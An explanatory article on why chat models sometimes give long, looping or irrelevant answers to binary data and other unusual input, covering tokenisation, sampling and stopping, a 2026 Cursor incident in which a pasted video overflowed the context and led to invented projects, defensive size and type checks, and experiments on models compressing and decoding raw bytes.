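# Long incoherent output from language models given binary data and other unusual input

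## How a chat model reads text, writes an answer and decides to stop

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and a chat model is a language model trained further to answer messages as an assistant. People sometimes give a chat model input that nobody would write to another person, such as the raw bytes of a file, a block of encoded data, a line of stray punctuation or a rare string of characters. Some of them have received very long answers that repeat one phrase, turn into nonsense or discuss something unrelated to the request. Researchers call this degeneration, or degenerate output. They have studied repetition and failure to stop in controlled experiments since 2019, but public evidence about raw binary input is thin and consists mostly of individual reports. Understanding either kind of evidence requires knowing how a model turns a user's message into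 a reply.

### From bytes to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, numbers from 0 to 255 that programmers usually write as two hexadecimal digits. The rule that links bytes to characters is nearly always UTF-8. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which 98.5% of websites use it. The message "Is 3 lower than 5?" has 18 characters, and UTF-8 stores each as one byte. The word "lower" becomes 6C 6F 77 65 72. Characters outside the basic English set need two to four bytes. For example, the Devanagari letter अ becomes E0 A4 85.

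UTF-8 also forbids many byte sequences. A byte between 80 and BF can only continue a character that an earlier byte began, and a few values, such as FF, are never allowed. Video files do not follow these rules, so a program that decodes one as text soon reaches bytes that stand for no character. It must then stop, drop the bytes or replace them. Software often substitutes U+FFFD, the replacement character, which many screens show as a question mark in a black diamond. This destroys information, because different invalid bytes become the same symbol. Someone who thinks they sent a model a video may have sent it thousands of replacement characters.

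A separate program, the tokeniser, cuts the text into tokens, which the network works on instead of characters. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a single byte, and each has its own number in a fixed vocabulary. Most tokenisers descend from byte pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to text. The procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair of symbols into a new symbol. From a dictionary of four words (low, lowest, newer, wider), it learns to merge "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low", and it learns "er" as a word ending. It can then split "lower", which is not in the dictionary, into "low" and "er".

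A byte-level tokeniser runs the same procedure on bytes. In the sample message it would merge 6C and 6F, add 77 to make "low", and merge 65 and 72 into "er". Firestone and colleagues explain that bytes are attractive because 256 values can represent any input, whereas a vocabulary that starts from characters needs thousands of initial entries for acceptable coverage. The drawback is that a character can be split across tokens. In OpenAI's cl100k_base vocabulary, the letter अ becomes one token for E0 A4 and another for 85, and neither means anything alone.

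The tokeniser's merges reflect the text on which its builders counted pairs, so common words end up as single tokens. Arbitrary bytes match few merges and break into short pieces, so a small file can become a very long input. Some strings have their own token, but that token hardly ever appears in the network's training data.

When the model writes, its tokens are converted back into text, and this step can fail too. Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Perplexity*, trained a small byte-level model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but its ability to write valid UTF-8 took 4.2 billion, and it had more trouble with rare characters than common ones. A stray replacement character in an answer may therefore come from the model, or it may come from the display software.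 Firestone and colleagues show that decoding each token as it arrives can give a different result from decoding the whole answer at once.

### The chat template

The user's message is only part of what the network receives. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe how a commercial service usually prepares the input. The service joins the user's query, the provider's own instructions and the conversation so far into one context, splits it into tokens, and looks up an embedding for each token. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the network, which learns these numbers during training.

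The chat template separates the joined pieces with special tokens that users normally never see. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the model's turn. For the sample message, the network receives a single row of tokens containing, in order, the provider's instructions, the marker for the user, the tokens of "Is 3 lower than 5?", a closing marker and the marker that opens the reply. *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of the subject, describes a simpler arrangement in which one special token separates the prompt from the generated text.

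A base model has learned only to continue text, so it doesn't distinguish between turns. Given the question about 3 and 5, it might well write a page of similar quiz questions, which would be a good continuation of the text but useless as an answer. A chat model learns to answer once and then stop in its later training, and this behavior depends on the markers.

### Choosing the next token

For every position in the answer the network computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. A formula then turns the scores u into probabilities, with a setting T that engineers call the temperature:

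p(i) = exp(u_i / T) / Σ_j exp(u_j / T)

Suppose the model has written "Yes, 3 is lower than 5" and only three tokens can come next: a full stop with a score of 2, a comma with a score of 1, and the end-of-turn token, which ends the answer, with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 widens the gaps, giving roughly 87%, 12% and 2%, while raising it to 2 narrows them, giving 51%, 31% and 19%. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) points out that a temperature of 1 reproduces the distribution the model learned.

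The service then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the full stop. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Many services sample from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. With p at 0.9, nucleus sampling keeps only the full stop and the comma, which together make up 91%. The end-of-turn token is not on the list, so the answer cannot end at this step.

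The model adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs again on the whole sequence to predict the next one. An odd token early in an answer is therefore part of the input for every later prediction, and a repeated phrase becomes more likely each time it appears.

### Why the length of an answer depends on the probability of stopping

An answer ends when the model produces the end-of-turn token. If that never happens, the service cuts the answer off at a maximum number of tokens. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (2026) treats the length of a text as random and defines it as the step at which the end token first occurs.

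A simplified case shows how strongly the length of an answer depends on the probability of stopping. Suppose that probability is the same number q at every token, and let L be the mean length. The model always produces one token, and with probability 1 − q it continues, in which case the expected number of remaining tokens is again L. So L = 1 + (1 − q)L, which gives L = 1/q. The mean is 500 tokens at q = 0.002 and 5,000 at q = 0.0002, although a user watching the text appear could not tell the two probabilities apart at any single step. The chance of a very long answer differs far more than the mean does. An answer has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of still running after 5,000 tokens with the larger value of q, and a 37% chance with the smaller.

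In real models, q varies as the text is written. A good model should keep it close to zero in mid-sentence and raise it steeply once the answer is complete, and how well it does this depends on its training. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026) tracked the end token's probability in models that write reports on chest X-rays. This probability peaked sharply where the reference report ended in models explicitly trained on the end token, but was low there in variants without that training. Weighting the end token more heavily reduced writing past the end, though it could also make reports end too early. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captions, reviews earlier findings of translation systems that stopped too soon and caption models that kept writing after they had covered everything in the picture.

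Later training can also weaken the signal to stop. *TD-DPO* (2026) compared methods of training models for clinical dialogue about autism. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, left the end token with a lower probability after the proper end of an answer than plain training on example answers did. It also produced more cases in which a strong signal to stop never developed, which the paper associates with degraded and collapsed output. The setting is narrow and the link to collapse is only an association, but the finding fits an older result. In experiments on three tasks, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that learning to predict the end token makes networks track how much they have written, in a way that carries over poorly to lengths beyond the training data. An answer that has run past its natural end may therefore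 have reached a length at which the model has learned little about stopping.

Chen and colleagues directly measured how the probability of stopping relates to answer length. They averaged the end token's probability over whole answers to 100 questions, with and without interventions that lengthen answers, such as a hidden instruction to elaborate. The first intervention lowered the average sharply and produced most of the extra length, while stronger versions changed both much less. But a low probability of stopping explains only why an answer is long, since a thorough essay and an endless loop can both have one.

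The way a service picks tokens can also keep a model from stopping. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) proves that a model whose own distribution always leads to a finite text can still run forever under greedy decoding, top-k sampling or nucleus sampling, because the end token may be outside the list of permitted tokens at every step. The theorem establishes only that such models can exist, not how common they are. If the end token is always on the list and the probability of stopping never falls below some fixed positive number ξ, the chance of still writing after t tokens is at most (1 − ξ)^t, which shrinks to zero as t grows.

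They also measured the problem in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, after training it further on Wikipedia. With greedy decoding, 37.91% of its continuations had not ended after 500 tokens. A modified version whose stopping probability could only rise reduced this to zero, but its perplexity rose from 20.92 to 27.25, meaning it predicted text somewhat less well. These figures are of historical interest, since the model was tiny by later standards and had no training as an assistant.

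### Loops, incoherence and fluent irrelevance

Long bad answers fail in different ways, and the differences matter when looking for a cause. In a repetition loop, the same or nearly the same span recurs, often until the length limit. Incoherent text makes no sense, either within a sentence or from one sentence to the next, but does not repeat itself. Fluent but irrelevant text would pass as competent writing to someone who had not seen the request. Counting words makes loops easy to catch but does not reveal irrelevant text, which somebody has to find by comparing the answer with the input.

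Researchers first studied loops and incoherence in 2019 and 2020 as a problem of decoding, which is how tokens are picked from the model's probabilities. They used ordinary English as input. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a GPT-2 model with 762 million parameters write 5,000 continuations of web pages, each up to 200 tokens long. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

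| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Perplexity here measures how improbable the text was under the model's own probabilities. Greedy text was far too predictable, and nearly three passages in four ended in a loop. Sampling from the full distribution got rid of the loops but made the text much less predictable than human writing. Given a prompt about unicorns in the Andes, beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and favours the most probable, repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Full sampling went off topic, to talking cattle, lunch and television reporters. Holtzman and colleagues blamed full sampling's incoherence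 on the "unreliable tail" of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often, and they introduced nucleus sampling to cut it off.

Others attribute the fault to the model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 43% of the short word sequences in greedy output were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They reduced the repetition by training a model to give repeated tokens less probability. They took these results as evidence against the standard training objective, which rewards next-token prediction without taking whole generated texts into account. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave a theoretical explanation of why one remedy, cutting off the tail, helps. A suitable threshold guarantees that every sampled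 token could occur in the language at that point. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MIXCE*, reported no agreement on the cause.

### Out-of-distribution input

Calling binary data and strings of odd symbols out-of-distribution, meaning unlike what the model saw in training, is often accurate but explains little. The term covers very different inputs. A row of replacement characters repeats one symbol, while Base64, which writes any bytes as plain characters, four for every three bytes, yields familiar letters and digits in an order that no language produces. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so they often infer from a strange answer that the input was unusual, which makes the explanation circular.

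The label also doesn't predict which of the failures will appear. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence, though it is indirect. The questions were readable but impossible to answer fully, such as a request for 25 colours of the Olympic rings, which have only five. On the same questions, small models mostly repeated earlier items, while larger models and models with more training invented new ones. When the questions were about people who do not exist, the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. A higher temperature reduced repetition and increased invention. As a single answer got longer, a model with 12 billion parameters usually went from correct items to invented ones and then to repeating itself.

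The endings varied too. Some models produced the end token, some changed the subject and began a new list, and others continued until they reached their token limit. Ivgi and colleagues also searched for passages copied from training data and found none, although earlier work had linked such copying to out-of-distribution input.

The percentages come from plain-English questions put to models from 2024 and earlier, so they don't show how a current chat model treats a video file. But if the same input leads to a loop in one model and fluent invention in another, or in the same model at a different temperature, the input alone cannot explain the form of the failure. An explanation also has to include the model, the decoding settings, how much the model had already written, and the tokens it actually received.

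## A video file pasted into a coding assistant, 2026

In March 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent that can edit files and run commands, reported that the agent kept answering about projects the user had never worked on. The report, *!Reproducable!*, is one of the few public accounts of raw file bytes in a chat model's prompt where somebody looked at what the application had recorded. The user was building a website with Next.js, a JavaScript framework, and wanted it to cache videos. The agent's first suggestion caused an error, so the user added the error message from the terminal with a keyboard shortcut and pasted a link to one of the videos as an example, assuming the agent would see a web address.

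The agent seemed to hang for more than 30 seconds, then replied about software that the user did not have, written in languages the project did not use. The user repeated the request many times and got a different project each time. The user later gave Cursor the identifiers of five runs. Three were about applications in Flask, a Python web framework, that needed a login system, a user search and a like button respectively. The fourth was about a to-do list in Node.js, and the fifth was about automated builds for a Go program. In the fifth, the agent wrote that the user had said "Yes, please." to creating a file and that the chat had ended before the file existed.

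The user then found the prompt in the JSON files that Cursor keeps in the home directory. It was full of data from the video, which was about 15 MB. The prompt also contained a skill, a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, which the user guessed was for opening web links.

In the first post, the user named two models, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking on and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a follow-up, the user attributed four of the five runs to Opus 4.6 and one to Sonnet 4.6, so it is unclear which version of Sonnet was used. The failure did not appear with another video, or when the user copied only the text of the prompt into a new chat. To reproduce the failure, the user had to paste the link directly and attach the terminal error again each time. The user guessed that file size explained the difference between the videos, but had tried only a few.

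A Cursor staff member agreed that the video's binary data seemed to have entered the prompt and overflowed the context, and said this was a known type of issue. The suggested workaround was to avoid pasting direct links to media files, or to put them in backticks or a code block so that Cursor would treat them as plain strings. The thread closed without a published diagnosis.

The user described fluent but irrelevant answers, with no loops or incoherent text. The content of these answers offers more clues to the cause than a loop would.

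### What a pasted file becomes

A web address is only a few dozen characters long, so the editor must have fetched the file behind it. Another Cursor user reported the same behavior with images that month in *My agent keeps saying it is the start of the conversation*. Pasting a link to any online image from the browser made the agent summarise the chat immediately and then try "random stuff". Typing the same address by hand caused no trouble, which suggests the problem was in how the editor handled pasted links.

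An application that puts a file into a prompt first has to turn the bytes into characters. Three common conversions each produce different text from the eight bytes that open every PNG image, 89 50 4E 47 0D 0A 1A 0A.

| Conversion | Result | Characters | Can software recover the bytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 decoding with replacement | �PNG and four control characters | 8 | No |
| Hexadecimal | 89504E470D0A1A0A | 16 | Yes |
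| Base64 | iVBORw0KGgo= | 12 | Yes |

UTF-8 decoding fails at the first byte of the PNG header, since 89 cannot begin a character, and the decoder substitutes the replacement character. The next three bytes are the letters P, N and G, and the last four are control characters, including line breaks. If software stores this text as UTF-8 again, the replacement character takes three bytes, EF BF BD, and the header grows from eight bytes to ten. Any of the 128 byte values from 80 to FF would have given the same result in front of the P. Because of the substitution, a model never receives its tokens for bytes that valid text cannot contain.

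Hexadecimal writes each byte as two digits. Base64 takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 characters. The bytes 89 50 4E become iVBO, and 47 0D 0A become Rw0K. Only two bytes remain after that, so base64 adds an equals sign to complete the last set of four characters.

JSON files hold text, so Cursor must have converted the video to text somehow. The user's description of binary data in the file fits decoded characters better than base64, but it doesn't rule out base64.

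Either way, the result was far too long. Base64 turns 15 million bytes into 20 million characters. Ordinary text averages about four characters per token, and base64 probably breaks into shorter pieces. At two to four characters per token, the base64 text would be 5 to 10 million tokens. Decoding with replacement would give slightly fewer than 15 million characters, which is still more than 3 million tokens at four characters each.

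A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. In an earlier forum thread, *Unwanted summarization invocation*, Cursor's staff distinguished a standard range from a more expensive one of 200,000 to 1 million tokens. As base64, the video would have been 25 to 50 times too long for a 200,000-token window and 5 to 10 times too long for a 1-million-token window. A file of 300 to 600 kilobytes would fill the smaller window, and many photographs are larger than that.

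The model therefore read at most a fragment of the video, after the application had dropped or condensed the rest. This makes the incident limited evidence of how models react to binary data.

### Overflow, a wrong summary or a leak

The simplest explanation is that the video pushed the request out of the model's context window. The model would then have had its general instructions, some noise and perhaps no question, and it would have made up the kind of task that coding assistants usually get. This fits the long stall, the apparent role of file size and the variety of projects, since sampling can lead to a different invented task on every run. The user remarked that the projects looked like to-do lists and example integrations, as one would expect if the model fell back on common training material.

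It explains the "Yes, please." in the Go case less well. A model that had only lost the question would be unlikely to describe how an earlier chat ended. That detail reads like part of a conversation summary. When the context window is full, Cursor has the conversation summarised and gives the agent a fresh window containing the summary, according to Katz's article *Dynamic context discovery* on Cursor's website. Katz calls this lossy compression and warns that the agent may lose crucial details.

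Cursor users had been complaining about wrong summaries for months. In *Unwanted summarization invocation*, a user asked the agent to fetch up to 1,000 customer dialogues through an external tool. The results overflowed the context window, and after the summary the agent began writing an unrequested README file, the usual introduction to a software project. Staff replied that if summarisation starts during the first message, the agent lacks the information to continue properly. In October 2025, users reported the same unrequested README in *Issue with chat summary when using MCP tools*, after the agent had read large logs or used a browser. Staff confirmed they were seeing similar cases.

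The fullest collection of these reports is *Data contamination in Cursor conversations*. The first user was working on a JavaScript website when they found that the agent had received a summary about "My Python Project", with a request for a README. A search of the chat history and other files on the user's computer found no source for the summary. Other users then reported that, after a summary, their agents switched to building a Flask application that finds duplicate rows in CSV files. One was reverse-engineering a Windows program, and output from the analysis tool had quickly filled the context. Another saw context use jump from 15% to 100% in a single step. The first user later found that the agent on the same project had switched from the README to the Flask task.

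In *Agent bleed with someone else's codebase?*, Cursor's staff said that when the application summarised a chat, it was injecting a contaminated summary about a Flask CSV app. They counted at least six affected users, who were working on different kinds of project with several models and on all operating systems. One user could apparently trigger the fault by asking the agent to watch a web page in the browser and keep working until the page looked right.

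A single stored text could explain why different people got the same task in the Flask CSV reports, but not why one person got at least five tasks in the video case. Identical tasks could also occur without a stored text. If the model that writes the summaries receives an almost empty conversation and always picks the most probable token, it will invent the same conversation for everyone. With random sampling, the invented conversations would vary.

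This suggests that the video fills the window and triggers summarisation. The summarising model, which also has a limited window, would then receive mostly noise and describe a plausible coding session, and the agent would treat that description as a record of what the user said. Cursor's staff gave much the same explanation in *Cursor's Conversation Summarization BUG*, where an agent in the command-line version had found a supposed request for an AWS Lambda function, a small program that runs on Amazon's servers. They blamed hallucination during summarisation and said that summaries never draw on other users' data and that a fix had already shipped.

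The combined explanation fits the video case best. It accounts for the stall, the changing projects and the remark about an unfinished chat. The user with the image links also saw summarisation start just before the odd behaviour. Claude Opus 5 has invented documents from almost no input before, in July 2026, after a message of three dashes. But Cursor has not published the summariser's input for any of these conversations, so this remains an inference.

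The most serious possibility is that the text leaked from other users, as several people feared. The replies contained specific file names, such as one for a health-check controller, and scraps of apparent dialogue. The user with the video found no passwords or configuration data, and the projects were generic, but this is weak evidence against a leak because there were only five runs and many real people build to-do lists. The staff's denial concerned a different report, and an outsider cannot verify it.

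The agents' own explanations are almost no evidence of what went wrong. In *Agent response for user input that wasn't mine*, a user working on a personal website with Google's coding agent received a huge answer about setting up remote servers. When the user asked what had happened, the agent produced an apology and a claim that its internal context had become crossed. A model cannot inspect the servers that route its requests, so it can produce this explanation whether or not it is true.

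### Evidence that would decide between them

Cursor could probably settle the question from its logs. The user supplied five request identifiers, which should lead to the exact text that each model received and returned. If the answering model's input already contained the Flask or Go project, that model did not invent it, and Cursor could then check the summariser's input. If that input contained only fragments of the video, the summariser made the project up, but if it contained text from another account, there was a leak. If no model call in the conversation produced the summary, the application must have inserted it from somewhere else.

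Outsiders could also send the same text directly to the model, without Cursor, to see whether it still invents projects. They could then replace the video with readable prose of the same length in tokens. If the failure persisted, the cause would be the length of the input rather than the binary data. A short piece of binary data, well within the context window, would test whether binary data alone causes the failure.

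The existing reports suggest that incoherent output does not require binary input. Ordinary text from tools preceded many of the README cases. In *The answer to the question after cursor chat context summarized* (2026), a user of Opus 4.6 got completely disordered answers once a large task had triggered summarisation, after only two exchanges. In *Extreme topic change upon return to agent conversation* (2026), a user returned to a chat about software tests after 15 hours and found the agent writing in another language about a motorcycle animation.

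Only one of the related reports includes a repetition loop. The user in *Composer 1.5 gathering someone else's context of not related project/repository* was working on a game, with 74% of the context in use. They asked for a small code change and mentioned no binary input. The agent's reasoning turned to an unrelated project's picture format, and it produced a long string of line numbers and near-copies of one setting name, "projectSettingsOption_aspectRatio_720p". Staff linked this report to the video case and said a server-side fix for the main known cause was already in place. They didn't name the cause, and linking the reports doesn't show that they share one.

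### Other files that reached models as text

A bug that Cursor confirmed in July 2026 is a clearer example of byte conversion. Users had noticed that when they dragged a Word or Excel file into the chat, or referred to it with an @ sign, Cursor read the file as UTF-8. The person who reported the problem in *Cursor Can't Handle Attached DOCX Files* watched the network traffic and found the bytes EF BF BD in place of the original data, as in the PNG example. The same problem sometimes occurred with PDF files.

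The agent, however, worked around the problem by writing a small script to read the original file from disk. The user complained about wasted tokens, not strange answers. Staff advised people to export documents as plain text, or to attach PDFs with a button that extracts their text, but several users found that the button did nothing. Staff were still working on the faults in September 2026.

Small models without such tools can also recognise a garbled file. In *PDF upload + local Ollama models returns "encrypted/random characters"*, nga10601 described uploading a PDF to Surf, an application that can use models running on the user's own computer. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) responded that the PDF appeared to be encrypted or unreadable, and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) called it a random string of characters. Both answered questions correctly when the user pasted in text from the same document.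 The user suspected that Surf was passing on raw or base64 data instead of extracting the text, but had not seen the prompt.

In both of these cases, the model most likely received garbled data and responded sensibly, which is evidence against the idea that raw bytes alone make a model ramble. We can't infer much about how often models fail from two reports, especially since people who get a sensible response have less reason to report it.

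Binary files can also break the software around a model before the model reads anything. *Chat failure due to binary data from Code Execution*, by CiNoP, describes a Google AI Studio chat that became unresponsive after the model's own code created a binary file. CiNoP, a user without an inside view of the system, guessed that the fault lay in the program that indexes or tokenises files in the background. *When Coding Agents Meet Binary Files* (Bob, 2026) describes a fault with a known cause in gptme, another coding agent. Its tool for saving files first read the existing file as text to show what would change. If that file was an image or a database, the decoder raised an error and the save failed.

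### Checking the type and limiting the size

The surest protection is to keep raw bytes out of the prompt. A program can recognise many formats by their opening bytes, such as the PNG header, and can test whether a file is valid UTF-8. It then has to reject a binary file or convert it into something the model can use.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rejects piped prompts that are not valid text. A change to its code, *fix(exec): improve stdin prompt decoding (#9151)*, makes it read a piped prompt as raw bytes before decoding it. If the bytes begin with a marker for UTF-16, a text encoding, Codex converts them. If it cannot decode the bytes, it stops, reports the position of the first invalid one and suggests a conversion command. One of its tests uses the bytes C3 28, which Codex rejects at position 0 because C3 begins a two-byte character that 28 cannot complete. Codex would also reject a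 PNG file at position 0.

A UTF-8 check must run before software decodes a file with replacement, because the decoded result is always valid UTF-8. Base64 and some raw binary data also pass the check. Gptme's repair catches decoding errors and skips the comparison of old and new text. Its test appends "hello" to a file containing the bytes 00 01 02 03. All four bytes are control characters and valid UTF-8, although Bob describes them as non-UTF-8. The test therefore confirms that the file keeps its original bytes, but it never triggers the decoding error that the repair was meant to handle.

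Converting a file makes sense when the user wants to discuss it. Microsoft's *File Attachments in Chat* describes a server maintenance agent that sends images to a vision model, opens text and code with its workspace tools, and processes binary documents with Python. The agent accepts 31 file types and up to five files per message, with limits of 10 MB per file and 50 MB in total. A 15 MB video would exceed the per-file limit.

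Size limits are the second defence, and they also catch base64 and very long ordinary text. According to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*, an independent study of the program's code, Codex by default cuts each tool output to 10,000 bytes before adding it to the context. That would leave less than 0.1% of the video. By contrast, *Key Findings for Cursor's Web Fetch Behavior, Cursor-interpreted* found no fixed limit in tests where Cursor fetched web pages of up to 702 kilobytes, or about 179,000 tokens. A page of that size nearly fills a 200,000-token context window.

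Cutting long output can cause other problems. In *20k command result limit is far too little*, a Cursor user, charles, complained in early 2026 that the editor shortened long lists of code changes and that the agent then "goes a bit wild" trying to get around the limit. Staff replied that long terminal output confuses agents and uses more tokens. Katz describes a compromise in which Cursor saves a long tool response to a file and lets the agent read the end first, then more if necessary. He reports that this led to fewer unnecessary summaries. But in *Regression?*, a user described an agent that no longer saved large responses this way and instead repeatedly summarised its context.

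The troubleshooting guide for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covers both problems. If a file or tool output refills the context window several times in a row after automatic summarisation, Claude Code stops retrying and shows an error. If a single large paste has filled the window, the manual summarisation command may show a notice that there are too few messages to summarise. A check like that would prevent an application from using a model to summarise a conversation that has barely begun.

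The limits on tool output might not have stopped the video, because it arrived in the user's message. An application needs the same limits wherever it turns a link, an attachment or pasted content into prompt text.

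## Text models set to predict and decode raw bytes

Nobody outside Cursor knows exactly which bytes reached the model in the video incident, but researchers have given language models bytes of known origin and measured how well the models predict or decode them. The results are evidence against the simple claim that raw bytes make language models fail.

In the best-known experiment, described in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) tested whether models trained on text could predict photographs and recorded speech. They used Meta's Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, which were trained on web text, code and books.

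### Pixels and sound as characters

Some byte values above 127 do not correspond to characters that these models accept. The researchers avoided replacement characters by changing the data so that every byte was a valid character. They cut greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels from photographs and laid the rows end to end to make 2,048 bytes, each giving one pixel's brightness from 0 to 255. They then halved each value and rounded down to bring it into the range 0 to 127, which covers the basic English character set. A mid-grey pixel of 131, for example, became 65, the code for a capital A. Rounding loses one bit per pixel, which they stored separately and counted in the final size. They treated the speech in the same way, after reducing each sample of the sound wave from two bytes to one.

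After tokenisation, the model received what looked like a random mixture of letters, punctuation and control characters.

### How prediction becomes compression

Arithmetic coding turns a model's predictions into a compressed file. Likely symbols take few bits and unlikely ones take many. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length of the file in bits:

length ≈ Σ_i −log2 p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1))

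A symbol to which the model assigns a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to encode. If the model assigns equal probability to all 256 byte values, each byte takes eight bits and the file does not shrink. A byte with an assigned probability of only 1/65,536 takes 16 bits, so a bad predictor can make the file larger. Training minimises the average number of bits per symbol, as *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) points out, so researchers can estimate compression without producing a compressed file.

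Delétang and colleagues illustrate the method with the string AIXI and a model that knows only the letters A, I and X. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and gives each letter a share of it equal to the letter's probability. The first letter, A, has a probability of 0.45, so the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. The second letter, I, has a probability of 0.6 after an A and narrows the interval to 0.09–0.36. (The paper prints 0.3 here, but its interval requires 0.6.) The remaining two letters narrow it to 0.322–0.341.

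The width of this interval, 0.019, is the product of the four probabilities, and −log2 0.019 is about 5.7 bits. The coder must use a whole number of bits and find a binary fraction whose range fits inside the interval. The digits 0101010 cover the range from 0.328125 to 0.3359375, which fits. Seven bits therefore replace the 32 that four one-byte characters would take, and a decoder with the same model can recover the string exactly.

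### Better than PNG and FLAC

The next table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. PNG is a compressed image format, and FLAC is a compressed audio format. The small Transformer, which has the same kind of architecture as the large models, was trained only on Wikipedia.

| Compressor | Image patches | Speech | Random bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 58.5% | 32.2% | 100.0% |
| FLAC | 61.9% | 30.9% | 107.8% |
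| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8% | 228.2% | 224.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 53.4% | 23.1% | 103.2% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0% | 21.0% | 100.8% |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, and does not explain the difference. On either set of figures, a text model predicted pixels and sound well enough to compress them more than formats designed for them. Using a model this way would be a poor way to save disk space, because Llama 2 takes up 14 GB and the researchers were compressing 1 GB at a time.

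The small Transformer more than doubled the size of the images. It used about 17 bits for each eight-bit byte, which means it often gave high probability to the wrong byte. A text model can therefore predict unfamiliar bytes very badly, and its size and the variety of its training data matter. Chinchilla's predictions generally improved as it processed more of each 2,048-byte sequence, although its parameters stayed fixed. Delétang and colleagues conclude that it was learning patterns from the context, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. They allow that the training data may have included some of the images or sounds as text from the web, but consider this unlikely.

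The results were much worse when the researchers had the same model write bytes. They gave Chinchilla 1,024 bytes of speech, and the next 1,024 bytes it produced fell into a loop. When they gave it the left half of each row of an image, it produced an incoherent right half, although this looked less noisy than the output of gzip, an ordinary compression program they had turned into a predictor. Chinchilla's continuation of a Wikipedia article was fluent.

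During the compression test, the model predicts each byte from the true preceding bytes, so a wrong prediction doesn't affect later ones. When the model generates text, each prediction becomes part of its input, so an error can affect later ones. A model that predicts a sequence well can therefore still loop when it has to continue that sequence.

The experiment also leaves out most of what happens in a chat. Neither model received a question, so neither had to work out what a user wanted or when to stop. Predicting a file's bytes well doesn't guarantee a useful answer about the file, and a chat model that predicts them badly could still correctly reply that the file is unreadable.

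### Compressed and encrypted bytes

The last column of the table shows the limit of the method. In truly random data, every byte value is equally likely whatever came before, so even a perfect model needs eight bits per byte. Llama 2 and Chinchilla came close to that, at 103.2% and 100.8% of the original size.

Compressed files are nearly as hard to predict. A compressor removes regularities, and a better compressor could use any that remained to shrink the file further. Encrypted files are similar because encryption is designed to make its output look random to anyone without the key. Both kinds of file usually have some readable structure, such as a header that identifies the format, but a model can learn little from the rest.

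Delétang and colleagues used plain pixel values and sound samples, in which each byte resembles its neighbours. Many of the files people upload, including videos, JPEG photographs and Word documents, store most of their contents compressed, which removes most of that resemblance. The success with plain pixels therefore doesn't suggest that a model could predict the 15 MB video in the Cursor case, even if it had received every byte intact.

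A decoder can recover the original from compressed text, so the compressed text isn't strictly random, but a neural network has trouble finding the pattern. *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers* (2026) describes earlier work that trained Transformers on text compressed by arithmetic coding. To make training easier, the researchers divided the text into windows of equal information and periodically reset the coder and the context of the model that supplied the coder's probabilities.

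Base64 adds some structure to random bytes without making their content predictable. A model can learn that the next character will be one of 64, which reduces its loss from eight bits per character to six, but it cannot do better than that. Decoding is different because the input completely determines the answer, so a model can in principle decode a random string perfectly even though it could never have predicted it.

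### How accurately models decode

*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, contains 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, from common words to cryptographic keys. Models had to encode and decode each string without using tools or writing out their reasoning. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting because its interface could not switch reasoning off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the answers exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7% and GPT-5 got 65.8%. When the test accepted answers at least 95% similar to the correct one, the two Claude models rose to 91.6% and 89.7%, so many of their wrong answers had only a few wrong characters.

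Models did much worse on longer strings. On random strings of about 130 characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% perfectly and encoded 42%. It was the only model that decoded any random strings of about 800 characters or more, and it recovered one private key of about 1,700 characters. No model encoded strings of that length. Models with around 8 billion parameters failed on almost everything except some common words.

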